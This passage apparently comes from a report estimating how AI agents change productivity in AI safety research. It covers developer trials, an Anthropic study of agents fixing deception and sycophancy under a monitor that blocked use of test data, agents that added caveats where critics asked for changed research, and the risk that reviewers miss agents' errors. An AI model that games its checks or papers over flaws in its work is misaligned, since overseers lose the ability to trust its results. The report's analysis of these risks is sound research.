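The best controlled evidence comes from programmers, whose work overlaps with technical safety research. METR (2026) describes two trials in which experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each one. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a literature review, adds three trials inside companies, with a total of 4,867 developers. The last column of the table converts each result into a productivity factor. For example, if AI reduces the time a task takes by 18%, the factor is 1/0.82, or 1.22.

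| Trial | Result with AI | Implied q |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025, 16 developers | Tasks took 19% longer | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| METR, from August 2025, 10 of the same developers | Tasks took 18% less time | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) |
| METR, from August 2025, 47 new developers | Tasks took 4% less time | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |
| Three company trials | About 26% more tasks completed | 1.26 |

METR considers its second trial unreliable and its estimates probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The ranges for both groups include no gain, and the range for the returning developers also includes a 1.5-fold gain.

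Self-reports give higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 3 times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know that people judge such gains badly, reported the smallest ones. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work in two of these cases, and concluded that both respondents were exaggerating.

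The survey's median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. If these factors applied to safety researchers and headcount grew by 21% a year, effective labour would have grown by 1.21 × 2/1.3 − 1, or 86%, in the first year and would grow by 51% in the second. More than two-thirds of the first year's growth (measured in logarithms) comes from the self-reported factor. METR's first trial is a reason for caution, since it found a factor of 0.84 for February to June 2025, while the survey's respondents recalled 1.3 for March 2025. The trial studied different people, but they also believed that AI had made them faster.

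Measures of output can mislead too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 post for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents have more than doubled what an individual researcher there gets done. Even on his favourable reading, the gain could be far less than eightfold. Extra code also creates work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains.

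### Agents that look for alignment fixes

The most direct test on safety work is an August 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

For each failure, four agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and read its score on a shared leaderboard before trying again. A monitoring program blocked methods that used the test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The score was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

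share closed = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A model that improves from 60% honest answers to 90% has closed three-quarters of the gap to 100%. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

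The human comparison group was 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each already written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

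Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it overstates how good their method was. If random variation in the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 8 points above its true performance.

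In the headline result for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that this proposal closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap.

None of these results measures q. Measuring it would require comparing researchers who have agents with similar researchers who do not, and giving both groups time to revise their work. The study's closest test was whether people improve the agents. On this kind of task, a researcher's idea added little. Thirty runs that started from one did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

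Five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding GPUs, at about $4 an hour of model time for each agent. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The evidence is weaker than in the main study because the agent optimised for Petri, an automated audit of a model's behaviour, which also produced the final score. The main study used Petri as an independent check.

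### Agents on open-ended questions

Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model credits and separate GPU credits. One question, about the personas that language models adopt, came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agents' version as they would a conference submission.

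The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. In one run they planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. They left more than half of their model credits unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

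A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. But two questions are a tiny sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also note that nobody knows how much of AI research is open-ended in this sense.

That proportion matters because it limits the productivity factor. Let s be the share of a researcher's work that agents take over, and c the time she still spends instructing them and checking the results, as a fraction of the time the work used to take. Then

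q = 1 / (1 − s(1 − c))

If agents do half of a researcher's work, and checking it takes a quarter of the time she used to spend doing it, her productivity multiplier q is 1.6. If checking takes 60% of that time, q is 1.25. If checking takes longer than doing the work did, q falls below 1, which is one possible explanation for the result of METR's first trial. Even with no checking, q can't exceed 2 while she still does half the work herself.

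### Resolution's plan

Resolution, which has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, is betting that agents can take over some of the harder half of the work. It brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to AI. It aims to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff two years after launch.

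In its launch post, Resolution argues that most safety work at AI companies is reactive and gives no principled reason to expect that a model which behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. It wants to find such reasons, for example by proving, under simplifying assumptions, that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare given enough training and data. Experimenters would then try to match the proof's conditions as closely as possible in real training.

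Resolution argues that the time has come because of two developments. Coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025, which makes automated experiments feasible. Frontier models have also begun to do original mathematics, and Resolution cites the recent disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. It expects theory to suit automation because proofs provide a second check against false progress, alongside experiments. That is a reasonable answer to the failures Kirgis and colleagues found, but only for questions that someone has already stated precisely. Resolution accepts that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models do not yet have the judgement of the best researchers.

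It therefore plans to start with people and agents taking turns on a shared body of work, much as programmers already use coding agents, and to automate more as it learns to catch errors. It is not confident that automation will work in time. An outsider could judge progress by asking independent mathematicians to grade a random sample of the results it produces each year, and by recording how many hours of human work each result took.

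### Checking, compute and the race with capabilities

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument against counting agents' output at face value. (Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, is a co-author.) Unlike proving a theorem, some tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people judge them badly. One example is deciding what a set of tests implies about how a more powerful model will behave. If people train agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. In many sciences later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment a mistake could come to light only after a company had deployed a dangerous system.

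They also warn that agents built on the same model will tend to make the same mistakes. If n studies each have the same uncertainty, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, together they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent studies. With ρ = 0.2, 100 studies are worth 4.8, and 1,000 are worth 5.0. An analyst who treated ten times as many papers as ten times as much research would be badly wrong.

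Bowkis and colleagues accept the possible objection that human researchers also share assumptions and make errors that reviewers miss. The disagreement is about whether agents' errors are harder to find. Planting known errors in human and agent papers would not settle this, because the test would miss the kinds of errors nobody thought to plant. Tracking how many published results from each source fail to replicate within two years would be slower but more informative.

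Compute is the second limit. The agents in the Anthropic study could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only about 30 minutes on one GPU. Studying failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days requires much longer and more expensive runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how research can stall when people, compute and AI capability depend on one another and one runs short.

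Suppose a lab increases its staff by 25% and its compute fourfold. If staff and compute can substitute for each other, with research output proportional to L^0.6 × K^0.4 (L for people, K for compute), output doubles. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of a researcher's attention, output rises by only 25%. The exponents 0.6 and 0.4 are assumptions, and nobody has published estimates for safety research.

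The last limit is that the same tools speed up work on more capable AI. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve, so agents may help them more. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026) and Chen and colleagues both raise this possibility. Glass.ai found that 3.4% of staff at four AI companies work on safety. If q were 1.5 for safety staff and 2 for everyone else, safety's share of effective labour would fall to 2.6% even if nobody changed jobs.

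Faster AI progress also leaves safety researchers less time. A researcher whose tools make her 1.5 times as productive does 7.5 years' worth of work in five years. But if AI tools bring dangerous systems forward from five years away to three, she does 4.5 years' worth before they arrive, less than the five she would have done without the tools. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of model ability, currently makes AI research about 9% more productive. They estimate that progress would accelerate by itself at 15%. They call the calculation rough and say that the 9% has been rising.

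### Newcomers

In the company trials, the least experienced developers gained the most, which suggests that AI tools make it easier for newcomers to start. A biologist who could not have written training code in 2022 can now ask an agent for it. But the managers MATS interviewed said senior engineers gain more from newer tools, because they notice when an agent's code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. Both could be true, because the tools differ. Most controlled trials used tools from 2024 or earlier, which typically completed a programmer's own code, whereas newer agents write whole features that somebody has to judge.

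Losing junior jobs would affect the size of the field more than the productivity gains from AI tools would. The fall in demand for junior technical work that employers described to MATS could come within two to five years. Resolution does not plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and acknowledges that this could reduce opportunities for them. Under the mentor model's illustrative values, if losing those jobs halved the share of trainees who become mentors, growth would fall from 10% to 4% a year. A one-time 1.5-fold productivity gain would make up for that for about seven years. After that, the field would have less effective labour than if it had kept training people and never adopted the tools.

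A fellowship could test how agents affect learning by asking a randomly chosen half of its fellows to work without them for the first month, then asking all fellows to review the same agent-written experiment containing several planted mistakes. If the half that started without agents found more of the mistakes, early practice by hand would be worth protecting. An analyst could also track entry-level hiring by recording each year what share of new research hires had less than two years' experience.

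### What to record beside FTEs

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research. Several would fit into an organisation-by-organisation count of safety researchers.

| Record | Unit | Use |
|---|---|---|
| People | FTEs, split into senior and junior | Keeps the series comparable with earlier counts |
| Agent hours | Hours run on safety work, by model | Shows how much work no longer appears in the headcount |
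| Human time on agents' work | Hours spent instructing and checking | Gives an estimate of c |
| Compute | Dollars and GPU hours, with experiments separate from agents | Shows whether people or machines are the limit |
| Compute's share of research spending | Compute / (compute + pay) | Detects automation even when headcount is flat |
| Results that survive checking | Share of a random sample | Keeps volume from passing as progress |

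Agent hours should be recorded separately from researcher hours. The five agents in the Anthropic study could run for up to 240 agent-hours on each failure, or 2,400 on all ten. At 1,840 working hours a year, that equals 1.3 researcher-years. The same conversion would also count the agents that wrote the two rejected papers as safety researchers. The record should name the model, because an hour of Opus 4.8 in 2026 and an hour of its successor in 2028 will not produce the same amount of work.

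Compute's share of spending is easier to interpret. If a group of 20 spends $4 million on pay and $1 million on compute, the share is 20%. If it later has 25 people and spends $6 million on pay and $4 million on compute, headcount has grown by 25% and the share has doubled to 40%. The calculation should include donated compute.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists what AI companies already report about automation. OpenAI publishes how often people have to intervene in agents' tasks of different lengths, which is a rough guide to c, and Anthropic reports on contributors' productivity and its ability to oversee agents. For a count of the safety field, the companies would need to report these figures separately for their safety teams. Non-profits could include theirs with the accounts they send to funders, since grants increasingly pay for both people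 and machines.
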